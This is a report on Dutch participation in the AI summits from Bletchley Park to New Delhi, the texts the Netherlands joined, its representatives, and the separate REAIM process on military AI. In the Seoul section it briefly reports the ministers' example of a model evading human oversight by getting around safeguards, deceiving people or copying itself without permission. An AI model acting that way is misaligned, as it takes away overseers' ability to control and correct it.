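# The Netherlands at the international AI summits, 2023 to 2026

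## What are the AI summits, and who speaks for the Netherlands at them?

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence that began in the United Kingdom in November 2023. Heads of government and ministers attend, along with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the governments endorse joint statements. The Netherlands is on a list of participating or supporting countries from each of the four summits held so far.

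| Place and host | Dates | Official name | Stated theme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul, South Korea (UK as co-chair) | 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, France | 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, India | 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Economic growth and social good |

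Reports disagree about the New Delhi dates. The table follows Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) lists only 18 and 19 February, the days the Dutch government's *Prime Minister Dick Schoof Visits AI Impact Summit in India* gives for Schoof's participation. India's public broadcaster reported the adoption of the declaration on 21 February and said the summit had closed the day before, in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

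The summits' official names move from safety to action to impact, and the texts roughly follow. The Bletchley Park summit focused on frontier AI, the summits' term for the most capable general-purpose models. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participating countries saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models. By the Seoul summit, safety had become one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. Ministers there still discussed danger in more detail than the Bletchley countries had. In the statement reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would become severe.

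The agenda changed more in Paris. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists six priorities. The first is access to AI, and "safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second. The New Delhi summit continued in that direction. Its seven pillars, called chakras, include skills, wider access and energy efficiency. Trustworthy AI is also a pillar, but it is no longer the main reason for meeting.

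### How a summit produces its texts

Different people meet on different days of a summit, and each meeting can agree on its own text. At Bletchley Park, which brought together about 150 representatives, the attending countries agreed to the declaration on 1 November. On 2 November, leaders and their deputies met the main AI developers. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), "a number of countries" and the companies agreed at that meeting to a separate plan for state-led testing of new models before release. A country's support for the declaration therefore does not show that it joined the testing plan.

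At the Seoul summit, leaders and ministers agreed to separate texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, which has an annex on the science of AI safety, on 21 May 2024. Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. The Netherlands is listed only on the ministers' statement, so it did not sign the Seoul Declaration.

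These lists name countries but no people, so they don't show who represented the Netherlands. The Bletchley list is headed "The countries represented were", and the Seoul statement opens with "We, the Ministers of", followed by country names. The lists also grow after the summits. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, and the New Delhi total rose from 88 countries and organisations to 91 within three days, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). In Paris, the signatories also included universities, campaign groups and the AI company Hugging Face.

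The European Union has its own seat at the summits alongside its member states. A closing note to the Bletchley Declaration defines "countries" to include international organisations acting within their powers. The Paris list has one entry for the Netherlands and another for the "European Commission (and the 27 member states)", so the Dutch are in a sense listed twice. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* includes both the Netherlands and the EU among the endorsers. France, Germany and Italy joined the Seoul leaders' text in their own right alongside the EU, but the Netherlands took part at most indirectly, through the EU.

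None of the texts is legally binding. Governments "resolve", "recognise" and "affirm" in them, but there is no ratification procedure and no penalty for doing nothing. The signatories in Paris referred to the "voluntary commitments" of the first two summits. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the Indian text nonbinding, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. According to the British chair's summary, several participants at the first summit, at Bletchley Park, suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Binding rules on AI in the Netherlands come chiefly from the EU's AI Act.

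The series also leaves out military AI. A note at the head of the Paris statement restricts it to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with earlier summits. The note probably describes a habit more than a written rule, because the earlier texts contain no such sentence. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention military use, and the Seoul texts refer repeatedly to "commercially" or "publicly available" systems, which suggests a civilian focus without excluding armed forces outright. The closest thing to a stated boundary in 2023 is a remark in the chair's summary that military use was not the main subject on either day. The summary then welcomes REAIM, the separate process on military AI that the Netherlands had begun that February.

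### Ministers, state secretaries and the AI portfolio

A Dutch minister heads a ministry or holds a defined policy field. A state secretary (*staatssecretaris*) is a junior minister, who takes part of a ministry's portfolio and answers to parliament for it. The minister stays in charge of the general line. When Alexandra van Huffelen became state secretary for digitalisation in 2022, her task description, the Staatscourant's *Besluit Taakomschrijving Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), gave her a list of subjects "within the limits" of the policy set by the minister of the Interior. (The Staatscourant is the government gazette.)

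The difference between a minister and a state secretary tends to disappear abroad. When Van Huffelen was appointed, the Dutch IT magazine Computable reported that she could call herself minister of digitalisation in other countries, and she appears as "Minister for Digitalisation" in an English-language press release from the Dutch government in January 2024. A "Dutch minister" in an English account of a summit may well be a state secretary.

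No single ministry is responsible for AI, but for most of the period a state secretary at the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations led on rules for it. Van Huffelen's tasks included the national digitalisation strategy and standards for algorithms in government and society. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Besluit Taakomschrijving Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), in force during both Bletchley Park and Seoul, kept those tasks but did not mention artificial intelligence by name or international representation. The Staatscourant's *Besluit van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024) lists both for her successor, Zsolt Szabó, and made him responsible for European and international digital policy and for representing the country in the relevant bodies. So there is a written basis from July 2024 for sending the digital state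 secretary to an AI summit. For the first two summits, the basis is Van Huffelen's general brief and the title she used abroad.

Eddie van Marum took over the same tasks in June 2025 and was also responsible for repairing earthquake damage in the province of Groningen, under the Staatscourant's *Besluit Taakomschrijving Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

Economic Affairs handles the industrial side, meaning investment, talent and the use of AI by companies. It put 13.5 million euros into GPT-NL, a Dutch open language model. In practice the two ministries needed each other's approval. According to an internal Economic Affairs note, both the economic affairs minister, Dirk Beljaarts, and Szabó had to agree to a cabinet letter before it could go to parliament. The letter responded to a set of academic factsheets on how far the country depends on others for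 AI.

Defence has its own digital transformation strategy. Van Marum counted it among the foundations of Dutch digital policy in the Dutch government's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2025), his letter presenting the national strategy. Foreign Affairs treats AI as a matter of diplomacy. Its role became more visible in July 2026, when the ministers of Foreign Affairs and Foreign Trade joined the digital state secretary in sending parliament an international AI strategy. The plan includes training diplomats in AI and forming coalitions with like-minded countries, according to Holland High Tech's *Government launches international AI strategy* (2026).

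By then, the Dutch government's *Besluit houdende departementale herindelingen met betrekking tot digitale zaken en circulaire economie* (2026), a royal decree of 23 February 2026, had moved the lead on digital affairs from Interior to Economic Affairs and Climate. Willemijn Aerdts became state secretary there, and the Eerste Kamer (Dutch Senate)'s *Willemijn Aerdts* lists rules on AI and representation in international bodies among her tasks. Interior kept a role through its state secretary, Eric van der Burg, who coordinates the use of AI within central government, according to a profile from the Eerste Kamer (2026).

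| Cabinet | Office-holder | Post | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rutte IV | Alexandra van Huffelen | State secretary, Interior (digitalisation) | 10 January 2022 – 2 July 2024 |
| Rutte IV | Micky Adriaansens | Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy | 10 January 2022 – 2 July 2024 |
| Schoof | Zsolt Szabó | State secretary, Interior (digitalisation) | 2 July 2024 – 3 June 2025 |
| Schoof | Dirk Beljaarts | Minister of Economic Affairs | 2 July 2024 – 3 June 2025 |
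| Schoof | Eddie van Marum | State secretary, Interior (digitalisation added to Groningen) | 19 June 2025 – 23 February 2026 |
| Schoof | David van Weel | Minister of Foreign Affairs | In post when the cabinet ended, 23 February 2026 |
| Jetten | Willemijn Aerdts | State secretary, Economic Affairs and Climate (digital economy and sovereignty) | From 23 February 2026 |
| Jetten | Tom Berendsen | Minister of Foreign Affairs | From 23 February 2026 |

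Van Marum was already a state secretary when the cabinet fell, but the dates in his row cover only his time in charge of the digital portfolio. The Dutch government's *Kabinetsformatie 2025* (2026) lists the royal decrees of 23 February 2026, including those that dismissed all the outgoing state secretaries and appointed Aerdts. The government's *New minister of foreign affairs and minister of foreign trade* (2026) reports that Berendsen succeeded Van Weel.

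### Three summits under caretaker cabinets

The Netherlands had a caretaker (*demissionair*) cabinet at three of the four summits. A Dutch cabinet that resigns stays on as a caretaker until its successor takes office. Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet resigned on 7 July 2023 and stayed until 2 July 2024, so it was a caretaker during the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. Dick Schoof's cabinet had its full powers at the Paris summit. It became a caretaker on 3 June 2025, after the radical-right PVV withdrew its support, and was still one during the New Delhi summit.

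The limits on a caretaker cabinet come largely from convention and from parliament. According to *De procedure voor het controversieel verklaren* (2023), an explainer from the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), a resigned cabinet deals only with current business. The House can declare a subject "controversial", which keeps the cabinet from taking important political decisions on it before the next cabinet takes office. Committees draw up the lists of controversial subjects, which can include policy letters as well as bills. The record of a Senate (Eerste Kamer) debate shows a member quoting the constitutional scholar Prakke, who considered the most essential limit to be that a caretaker cabinet should not pre-empt its successor's policy unless necessary. This leaves room for urgent matters.

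Schoof described his position in similar terms in his statement to the Tweede Kamer on 4 June 2025, the *Verklaring van de minister-president*. He promised restraint with new policy and accepted that the House would decide which subjects could go ahead. The King had asked the remaining ministers to keep doing whatever they thought necessary in the interest of the Kingdom. Schoof named security, support for Ukraine, defence and trade, but not AI, among the subjects that could not wait.

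AI policy continued despite the cabinet collapses, with some delay. The Rutte cabinet published its vision on generative AI in January 2024, six months after resigning. Van Marum sent the House the national digitalisation strategy on 4 July 2025, a month after the Schoof cabinet fell, because the House's committee on digital affairs had asked for it. Beljaarts and Szabó had both approved the joint letter on AI dependence, but the cabinet fell before it was sent, and officials then had to ask their successors for approval again.

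Joining a summit statement fits within a caretaker cabinet's powers more easily than joining a treaty, because it requires no legislation or money and does not legally bind the next cabinet. Following up is harder, since a caretaker should hold back from new policy. The New Delhi declaration came out on 21 February 2026, two days before Rob Jetten's cabinet took over from the caretaker cabinet.

Jetten's coalition has just 66 of the 150 seats in the House and nearly broke up over a tax plan in November 2026. It agreed to carry on after four days of talks (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Jetten cabinet survives crisis as coalition agrees to carry on*).

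## Who represented the Netherlands at each summit, and what did it sign?

The Netherlands joined a joint text at all four summits, but it is less certain who represented it. The evidence consists of a government page about the prime minister's visit to New Delhi, an announced delegation for Paris, and a few remarks in a news report for Bletchley Park. No representative is named for Seoul.

| Summit | Dutch representative | Text the Netherlands joined |
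| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Probably Alexandra van Huffelen, state secretary | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul, 2024 | Unknown | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| Paris, 2025 | Dirk Beljaarts, minister, and Zsolt Szabó, state secretary (announced beforehand) | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Dick Schoof, prime minister | New Delhi Declaration |

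### Bletchley Park

The evidence for Van Huffelen is two remarks in *AI Safety Summit Day one*, a report on 1 November 2023 by the British IT magazine Computer Weekly. She applauded the idea of "having more people at the table to represent themselves", and said that everybody should be able to trust the digital world and control their own digital lives. She also wanted more voices from the Global South, because some research indicated that generative AI would widen the gaps between countries.

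Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reports that more than 100 civil society organisations signed an open letter before the summit calling it "a missed opportunity". They objected that big tech companies dominated a closed event that excluded the people most likely to feel the effects of AI, such as workers. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the British Trades Union Congress. Van Huffelen's remark about the table was similar to their complaint, although she probably had a seat there herself.

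Her remarks make it likely that she attended, but they don't show which sessions she joined or whether she personally agreed to the declaration for the Netherlands. No diary entry or letter to parliament has surfaced that would settle this. *AI Security Summit*, in the Dutch trade publication Computable, names Rishi Sunak, Ursula von der Leyen and Kamala Harris and mentions senior officials from nine countries, none of them the Netherlands. The only other evidence is her digital portfolio.

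Even a full attendance list would reveal little about the Dutch contribution. According to the programme, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the first day began with a plenary, after which governments, companies and researchers discussed the risks of frontier AI in mixed roundtables. The roundtables were closed, and the chairs summarised each table's discussion as a whole in a livestream at the end of the day. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, reported from one of them that uncertainty about AI called for "epistemic modesty".

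There is much less doubt that the Netherlands signed. It is on the official list of countries, and Computer Weekly reported that all 28 governments in attendance signed, along with the EU. France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Spain were the only other EU member states that attended in their own right.

The declaration is mostly about what the countries believe, with a short list of things they intend to do. They saw the main danger in frontier AI, which they took to include some narrower systems with harmful capabilities. Harm could come from deliberate misuse or from a failure to keep a model's behaviour in line with human intentions. The countries were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models amplifying disinformation. They thought the problem was partly that nobody fully understood the models' capabilities, which made those capabilities hard to predict.

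In response, the countries planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, supported by an international research network, and to each develop domestic policies in proportion to those risks. These policies include more transparency from developers, ways of measuring and testing models, and more expertise within government. In the text published by the UK government, the countries also placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies building the most powerful systems.

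This text was easy for the Netherlands to accept. The countries recognised that their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which left plenty of room for EU legislation. They set no deadline or minimum standard for the domestic policies. The only date in the text is 2024, when the countries promised to meet again.

The Netherlands was not part of the second day's more practical agreement on testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Dutch agreed that testing mattered, but they were not in the session where governments and developers discussed doing it together, although the EU was.

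The summit commissioned a report on the state of AI safety science. The Netherlands could possibly contribute through the expert advisory panel that the UK government planned for the report, "with representatives from participating countries". A seat on that panel would mean advising on the evidence, not getting access to a company's unreleased models.

### Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) lists the same ten countries and the EU that took part in the testing session at Bletchley Park. Its full title restricts it to participants "attending the leaders' session". The Netherlands did not attend that session, probably because it was not invited. There is no sign that the Dutch government objected to the text.

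The Netherlands had an indirect say in the EU's signature of the Seoul texts, though that signature does not count as a Dutch one. On 13 May 2024, eight days before the summit opened, the Council's secretariat asked the member states to approve the EU's signature on all three texts: the leaders' declaration, the annex on safety science and the ministers' statement (Council of the EU, *Informatie aan de Raad en verzoek om goedkeuring*, 2024). The request went to the committee of member states' ambassadors and then to the Council, and the Netherlands has a seat in both.

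The Netherlands stayed outside the annex, but the ministers agreed to similar cooperation the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to share good practice and datasets for evaluating models, and to work together on guidelines for safety tests. They would do so through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", so a country could take part without founding an institute of its own.

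In the same statement, the Netherlands joined a plan to identify thresholds at which risk would be severe without adequate safeguards. This is the most specific pledge it has joined at any of the summits. To find such a threshold, governments and developers would have to decide which capabilities could cause severe harm, then measure whether a model has them. The ministers also wanted to consider the model's setting, including its safeguards, its foreseeable misuse, the number of people it reaches and any larger system it is part of.

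They gave two examples of severe risk:

- A model could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could evade human oversight, for instance by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission.

The oversight example goes well beyond the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned only "issues of control". By joining the statement, the Dutch government accepted that a model's own behaviour could be a severe risk, even if nobody meant to misuse it. The ministers asked for more data on highly agentic models, which can act on their own over many steps, and recognised that governments and developers had to prevent the "misuse or misalignment" of such models.

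The pledge is still weak, because the ministers named no numerical limits, gave no organisation the job of setting them and did not say what should happen when a model crosses one. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, a little under nine months away. Some of the wording also matters less for the Netherlands than for the countries where the main developers are based. For example, the ministers recognised a role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". Their undertaking on rules for frontier models also covers deployment and use, so it applies to the Netherlands, which mostly imports its AI.

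The rest of the statement covers innovation and inclusivity. The ministers wanted small companies, start-ups and universities to have easier access to AI resources, and they encouraged low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres. They also intended to narrow digital divides between and within countries and to bring developing countries into joint work. Van Huffelen had asked for this at the time of the first summit, but the Bletchley Declaration already contained a passage on the digital divide, so the wording did not necessarily come from her.

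It is unclear who represented the Netherlands in Seoul. The statement opens in the name of "the Ministers", but the Netherlands could have sent an ambassador or a senior official instead. Van Huffelen is the obvious candidate because she was still responsible for digital policy in May 2024, but there is no public evidence that she travelled there.

### Paris

The announced Dutch delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025 consisted of Dirk Beljaarts, the minister of Economic Affairs, and Zsolt Szabó, the state secretary for digitalisation. Together they covered the industrial and regulatory sides of Dutch AI policy. The announcement establishes only who was due to attend, not which sessions they went to.

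The Netherlands signed the summit's main statement, as did France and the EU. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, which was the first real split among the governments that had led the summit series.

The signatories wanted to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration, steer AI's effects on work, make the technology environmentally sustainable and coordinate its international governance. They supported a network of observatories to study how AI affects the labour market.

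The Paris statement does not include the thresholds from Seoul, so signing it neither added to nor cancelled the most concrete safety pledge the Netherlands had made. The ministers in Seoul had also wanted the final version of the international report on AI safety in time for Paris, and it came out in time, in January 2025.

Two other texts have similar names. One is a declaration on weapon systems from the time of the summit. The other is the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, a diplomatic statement on frontier models published on 10 November 2026, 21 months after the summit.

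### New Delhi

Dick Schoof attended the summit in New Delhi on 18 and 19 February 2026. He is the most senior Dutch representative on record at any of the four summits.

Schoof urged governments and companies not to rush innovation without safeguards. He also had trade and partnership aims in India, which fitted the host's emphasis on economic growth. His appeal for safeguards was consistent with what the Netherlands had signed in 2023 and 2024, but no more specific. In September 2026, after Schoof had left office, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the government had published a much firmer call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier models.

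The Netherlands is on the published list of countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Schoof's role in the endorsement is uncertain because the declaration came out on 21 February, two days after his participation ended, and the list again doesn't include people's names.

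## How did Dutch officials connect the summits with military AI?

Dutch officials mostly did not connect the two. Since 2023 the Netherlands has promoted a separate series of meetings on military AI, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). In their main letters and strategies on AI, Dutch ministers never presented REAIM as a way of carrying out a commitment from an AI summit. The two processes share some vocabulary, and by 2026 the fear of losing control of AI systems was common to both.

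### The three REAIM meetings

REAIM is older than the AI summits. The Dutch government (2023) traced it to an April 2019 motion by the MP Koopmans and others in a letter to parliament of 23 June 2023. The ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence held the first conference in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley Park summit, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries took part, and 80 countries sent delegations.

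| Meeting | Text | Endorsing states | Notable absences from the list | Dutch ministers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, 15–16 February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Russia (not invited) | Wopke Hoekstra, Foreign Affairs, and Kajsa Ollongren, Defence |
| Seoul, 9–10 September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | China | Probably Ruben Brekelmans, Defence |
| A Coruña, 4–5 February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 on a later list | United States, China | Probably Ruben Brekelmans, Defence |

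Besides autonomous weapons, the programme in The Hague included sessions on nuclear command and control, cyber defence and intelligence analysis. Amnesty International asked visitors to sign a petition against killer robots while companies demonstrated robot dogs, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The two Dutch hosts stressed different things in a press release from the Dutch government (2023). Hoekstra promised that the country would keep pushing for international agreements, while Ollongren talked mostly about what AI could do for the armed forces, such as faster decisions and better protection for troops.

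The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) has 25 points and is not binding. Its endorsers pledged to work to keep humans "responsible and accountable" for decisions when armed forces use AI. They invited states to write national strategies for military AI and to share what they learn. They also recognised that states may end up at a military disadvantage if they adopt AI too slowly, but may cause accidental harm if they adopt it without enough testing.

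The Call to Action doesn't prohibit any weapon. When MPs asked why the cabinet hadn't used the conference to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons, the Dutch government (2023) answered that it had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to raise the subject's political profile and improve understanding of it. That approach brought in both the United States and China, which the ministers regarded as the two most important players.

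The ministers counted more than 50 endorsers in June 2023, while DutchNews.nl reported 60 at the end of the conference. Courthouse News reported that twenty of the countries present had not signed by then. The organisers did not invite Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine did not attend either, according to the South China Morning Post.

The second REAIM meeting was separate from the AI Seoul Summit, though South Korea hosted both in Seoul less than four months apart. The Netherlands co-hosted the REAIM meeting with Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom. In a letter to parliament of 15 December 2025, the Dutch government (2025) summarised the Blueprint for Action as covering explainability, traceability, reliability, data governance and human involvement in the use of autonomous functions. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military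 Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) describes it as a roadmap for establishing norms.

Lee reported for Reuters that China had endorsed the Call to Action but not the Blueprint. About 30 of the 96 countries present did not endorse the Blueprint, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). Lee's report from Seoul quotes Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, as saying "We are making further concrete steps", so he was probably there.

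The Netherlands worked with South Korea and Spain on the A Coruña meeting, in what the ministers called a troika, and offered to organise sessions and help secure a widely supported closing statement. In a later answer to parliamentary questions, the Dutch government described itself as a co-host of all three meetings, though it dated the Spanish one to 2025.

The A Coruña text is much more practical than the Call to Action. In the Pathways to Action, published by REAIM (2026), the endorsers invited states to:

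- review the legality of weapons that use AI
- test systems for defined uses, and keep audit trails and incident reports
- train the people who operate the systems, and their commanders
- appoint a national contact, for example a "Chief Responsible AI Officer"
- consider crisis-communication arrangements to prevent unintended escalation

Fewer countries signed this declaration. Only 35 of the 85 countries present had signed by the close, and the United States and China both opted out, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). (The article also says China stayed out in 2023, but the Dutch ministers' letter and Lee's report both contradict that.) Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.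 Several delegates instead blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. Both explanations are plausible, and the number of signatures doesn't support one over the other.

The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, including the Netherlands. The United Kingdom also endorsed it, although it had declined to sign the main statement at the AI summit in Paris a year earlier.

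Brekelmans told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because each wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself while its adversaries do not. He thought that because Russia and China were moving quickly, it was more urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use. Reuters doesn't explicitly say that he was in A Coruña.

### The Global Commission and the UN resolutions

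At the first meeting in The Hague, the Netherlands also announced a Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Its independent members and experts spent two years on a report with recommendations for states, armed forces and the AI industry. The report, *Responsible by Design*, came out on 23 September 2025, and Prime Minister Dick Schoof presented it to the UN General Assembly. He also attended the AI summit in New Delhi five months later.

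The commission's main idea is that responsibility has to be built into a military system from the planning stage. The states at A Coruña took note of the report, and their own recommendations included a "responsible by design" approach that runs from the earliest plans to decommissioning. This approach suited the meeting's central question, which, according to HCSS (2026), a think tank in The Hague, was how to turn principles into operational practice. The Dutch defence ministry was studying how to apply the recommendations to military organisations.

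In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea introduced the first United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, number 79/239. It affirms that international law, including humanitarian law and human rights, applies to the whole life cycle of military AI. It also called for the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others, and he published the resulting report in June 2025. The two countries then introduced a follow-up, resolution 80/58, which called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Both resolutions passed by large majorities, according to the ministers' letter of 15 December 2025.

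The ministers wrote that diverging geopolitical interests limited the prospects for international norms, and that regulation was hard because the same technology has civil and military uses.

### REAIM and the AI summits in Dutch policy documents

The policy documents are the best evidence of whether the cabinet saw a link between the summits and military AI. Ministers had several chances to explain one between January 2024 and July 2026.

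The Dutch government published its vision on generative AI, *Overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI*, in January 2024, two months after the Bletchley Park summit. A short passage on military security covers the risk that advanced AI could shift the economic and military balance between countries. The dangers that had dominated Bletchley Park, such as deliberate misuse and systems pursuing harmful goals, come under separate headings. Later in the document, the cabinet lists REAIM among international initiatives and describes its Call to Action as an important first step towards involving as many countries as possible. Neither military passage refers to a summit commitment.

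The separation is clearer in the letter of 12 December 2025 on AI in foreign policy, in which the Dutch government (2025) responded to five recommendations from the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV). The ministers discussed REAIM under the fourth recommendation, about taking the lead in international initiatives, and called the Netherlands a frontrunner. They discussed the AI summits under the fifth, about working with like-minded partners in the Global South, and did not connect them with REAIM anywhere in the letter.

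In the same passage on the summits, the ministers wrote that the Netherlands took part in Bletchley Park and Paris at the level of *bewindspersonen*, meaning ministers or state secretaries. They gave no names, but their statement strengthens the case that Van Huffelen was at Bletchley Park. They left out the AI Seoul Summit, which suggests that no minister or state secretary went. Participation in New Delhi was still under consideration two months before the summit.

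Three days later, the foreign minister, David van Weel, and Brekelmans signed the letter on military AI. It covers REAIM, the UN resolutions, the Global Commission and several smaller initiatives, but does not mention the AI summits. Van Weel had also signed the letter of 12 December, so he almost certainly knew about the summits. He and his officials most likely left them out because they regarded them as a different subject.

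The next cabinet sent parliament its international AI strategy, *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, on 3 July 2026 (Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts, 2026). In it, the cabinet promised to keep working on norms for military AI through REAIM and the UN. It also planned joint research with like-minded countries, defence institutes and companies into the conditions for responsible military AI. The strategy doesn't name any of the four AI summits.

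The strategy contains one indirect link, in a footnote. The cabinet listed misuse, unpredictable systems and "fundamental changes in the military domain" among the risks of AI, and cited the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley Park summit. Elsewhere, it grouped risky military applications with cyberattacks and disinformation as threats that call for an international response. By 2026, the cabinet was considering civil and military risks together, at least some of the time. But this does not show that it had decided to carry out a summit commitment through REAIM.

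The division of work between Dutch ministries probably explains much of this. The ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence ran REAIM and reported on it to parliament, while the known and announced Dutch representatives at the first three AI summits came from Interior and Economic Affairs. The AI summits were also restricted to civil uses, which gave officials little reason to connect them with military AI.

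Foreign hosts were a bit more willing to make the connection. The British chair welcomed REAIM in the summary of the Bletchley Park summit, and in September 2024 the South Korean foreign ministry named REAIM alongside the AI Seoul Summit as a basis for the country's leadership on AI. The ministry didn't suggest, though, that the military meeting was carrying out anything agreed at the AI summit in May.

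### Van Weel's speech and the shared language

Van Weel came closest to combining the two subjects in a speech at AI Summit Brainport in Eindhoven on 13 November 2025. That event is not part of the intergovernmental summit series.

In *How to trust AI on the battlefield*, Van Weel (2025) argued that countries suffer when they fail to make good use of new military technology. His example was the tank, which Britain and France introduced in the First World War and Germany used to much greater effect at the start of the Second. He had recently visited Ukraine, where AI was speeding up the analysis of satellite and drone images and had helped cut procurement times for defence equipment from two years to a few days.

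He then turned to the dangers, including autonomous systems that might take over critical infrastructure or produce biochemical weapons. "Are we building something that we will later lose control of?" he asked. These two dangers resemble the two examples of severe risk in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which the Netherlands had joined 18 months earlier.

Van Weel didn't mention that statement or its plan for risk thresholds. He cited REAIM and the UN resolutions as evidence that the Netherlands had seen early on that AI needed "safety belts". He said the government wanted to "accelerate safely", and that one condition was that there must always be interaction between humans and machines. This requirement is loose, because an operator who approves whatever a system proposes would meet it without exercising much judgement.

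The A Coruña text, three months later, also resembles the summit texts. The endorsing states listed "loss of control" among the risks of military AI. They also warned that capabilities might advance, as far as artificial general intelligence or even superintelligence, faster than the methods for checking them. However, their list of related developments since 2024 included the UN resolutions and the talks on autonomous weapons, but no AI summit.

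The remedies also differ. The thresholds planned at the AI Seoul Summit concern a model's capabilities, whereas the states at A Coruña focused on how armed forces use a system, through training, legal review and clear chains of command. The Call to Action could have joined these approaches, because its endorsers had recognised that AI develops mainly in the civil domain. They concluded that companies and researchers should take part in the military discussion, but not that civil safety commitments should apply to armies.

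### Autonomous weapons, from Paris to Geneva

The Netherlands treats autonomous weapons separately from military AI in general. The Dutch government (2022) observed that countries disagreed about what "meaningful human control" meant and whether a ban on fully autonomous weapons was necessary. By June 2023, the cabinet held that humans must retain their judgement when using such weapons. It wanted an international ban on autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with international law, and regulation of the rest. The ministers added that REAIM was no alternative to the formal UN talks on the subject.

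The declaration on human control of AI weapons, issued around the Paris summit in February 2025, fits this position well, but it is unclear whether the Netherlands joined it. Vindobona's *AI Action Summit in Paris* reports that Austria backed both this declaration and the summit's main statement, but does not give a Dutch position. Van Weel and Brekelmans did not mention the declaration in their December 2025 letter, which was detailed enough to include an observer's role in a UN dialogue platform. This is slight evidence that the Netherlands did not sign, though the ministers could have left out a declaration it had signed.

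The Dutch role in the formal talks is better documented. The Netherlands chaired the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026. Its aim was consensus on the elements of a possible future agreement, including a definition, prohibitions, human judgement and accountability. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 could give the group a new mandate. Ahead of it, the cabinet considered it important to include the states that develop or use these weapons. This position favours an agreement that the major military powers can accept, even if it is weaker.

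The cabinet set out this position eleven months before the conference, so it doesn't establish what the Dutch delegation argued for in Geneva.

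## What became of the summit commitments in Dutch policy on AI risk?

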